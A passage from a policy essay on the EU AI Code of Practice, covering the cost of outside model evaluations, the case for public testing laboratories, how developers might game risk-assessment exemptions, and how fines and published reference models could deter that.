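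Small firms would benefit most from public testing. Under the Code, a developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator, for example after advertising for 20 business days, may proceed without one, but must then allow for the additional uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. In effect, a shortage of evaluators widens the margin, mainly for start-ups, which may have to wait longest to find an evaluator. The AI Office "may provide support or resources" to small and mid-sized firms that ask for help, but the Code doesn't guarantee it.

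A public laboratory could also run some tests more cheaply than the developers could separately. Suppose five developers each want a trial like Hong and colleagues', but with 900 participants, half using the model and half using only the internet. Separate trials would need 4,500 people, while a joint trial would need 2,700 because it could compare all five models with the same internet-only group. At $20 an hour, paying participants would cost about $8.4 million instead of $14 million.

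The EU has begun to build expertise. The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), coordinated a pool of experts who developed methods for judging when models might pose systemic risks. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts on "embedded evaluations" of such models. None of these steps gives a start-up a laboratory it can book. Public testers also need access to the models, and the British MPs' report lists the lack of legal powers to obtain it as another gap.

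### Can developers game the exemptions?

An exemption gives developers an incentive to make their models look harmless. A developer could choose a favourable reference model, select benchmarks on which the new model does badly, or stop the second test as soon as the result looks good. Martino Lena points out that developers use their own judgement to decide what counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to say so. This is a particular problem in biology, where companies' results are hard to compare.

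Campos, who runs the risk-management organisation SaferAI, replies that the Code's structure makes gaming harder. Each specific measure serves a broader commitment to keep risks acceptable, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous model because it met the wording of an exemption. A developer who uses Appendix 2 must also explain to the AI Office how the model meets each condition. The report must describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more.

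The Office can also run its own tests, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $150 million. If cheating saved only the $1.5 million assessment from the earlier example, a 1% chance of the full fine would cancel the gain. If cheating avoided a four-week delay that would cost $19 million, it would take a chance of about 13%. Fines are therefore a weaker deterrent when an exemption affects the release date.

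Martino Lena would add a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims. Developers could still decide when to stop testing, but outsiders could see what they had decided. This would help expose a convenient comparison, but only if developers described their choices accurately.

Exemptions also require paperwork. If claiming one costs €100,000 and would save €410,000 in outside evaluations, it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 24%. Because the cost is fixed, it weighs most on a start-up with a single model. The Code reduces the burden slightly by letting small and mid-sized firms give less detail in their reports, and by allowing one report for several models that can only be understood together.

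A regulator could do more by publishing a list of reference models, with their benchmark scores and the margin required for each. Any developer could then run the benchmarks and learn within days whether its model was likely to qualify. Newcomers would gain most, because they would no longer need detailed knowledge of a rival's model. But developers could train their models to score just below the published figures, so the regulator would have to keep some test questions secret and run those itself.
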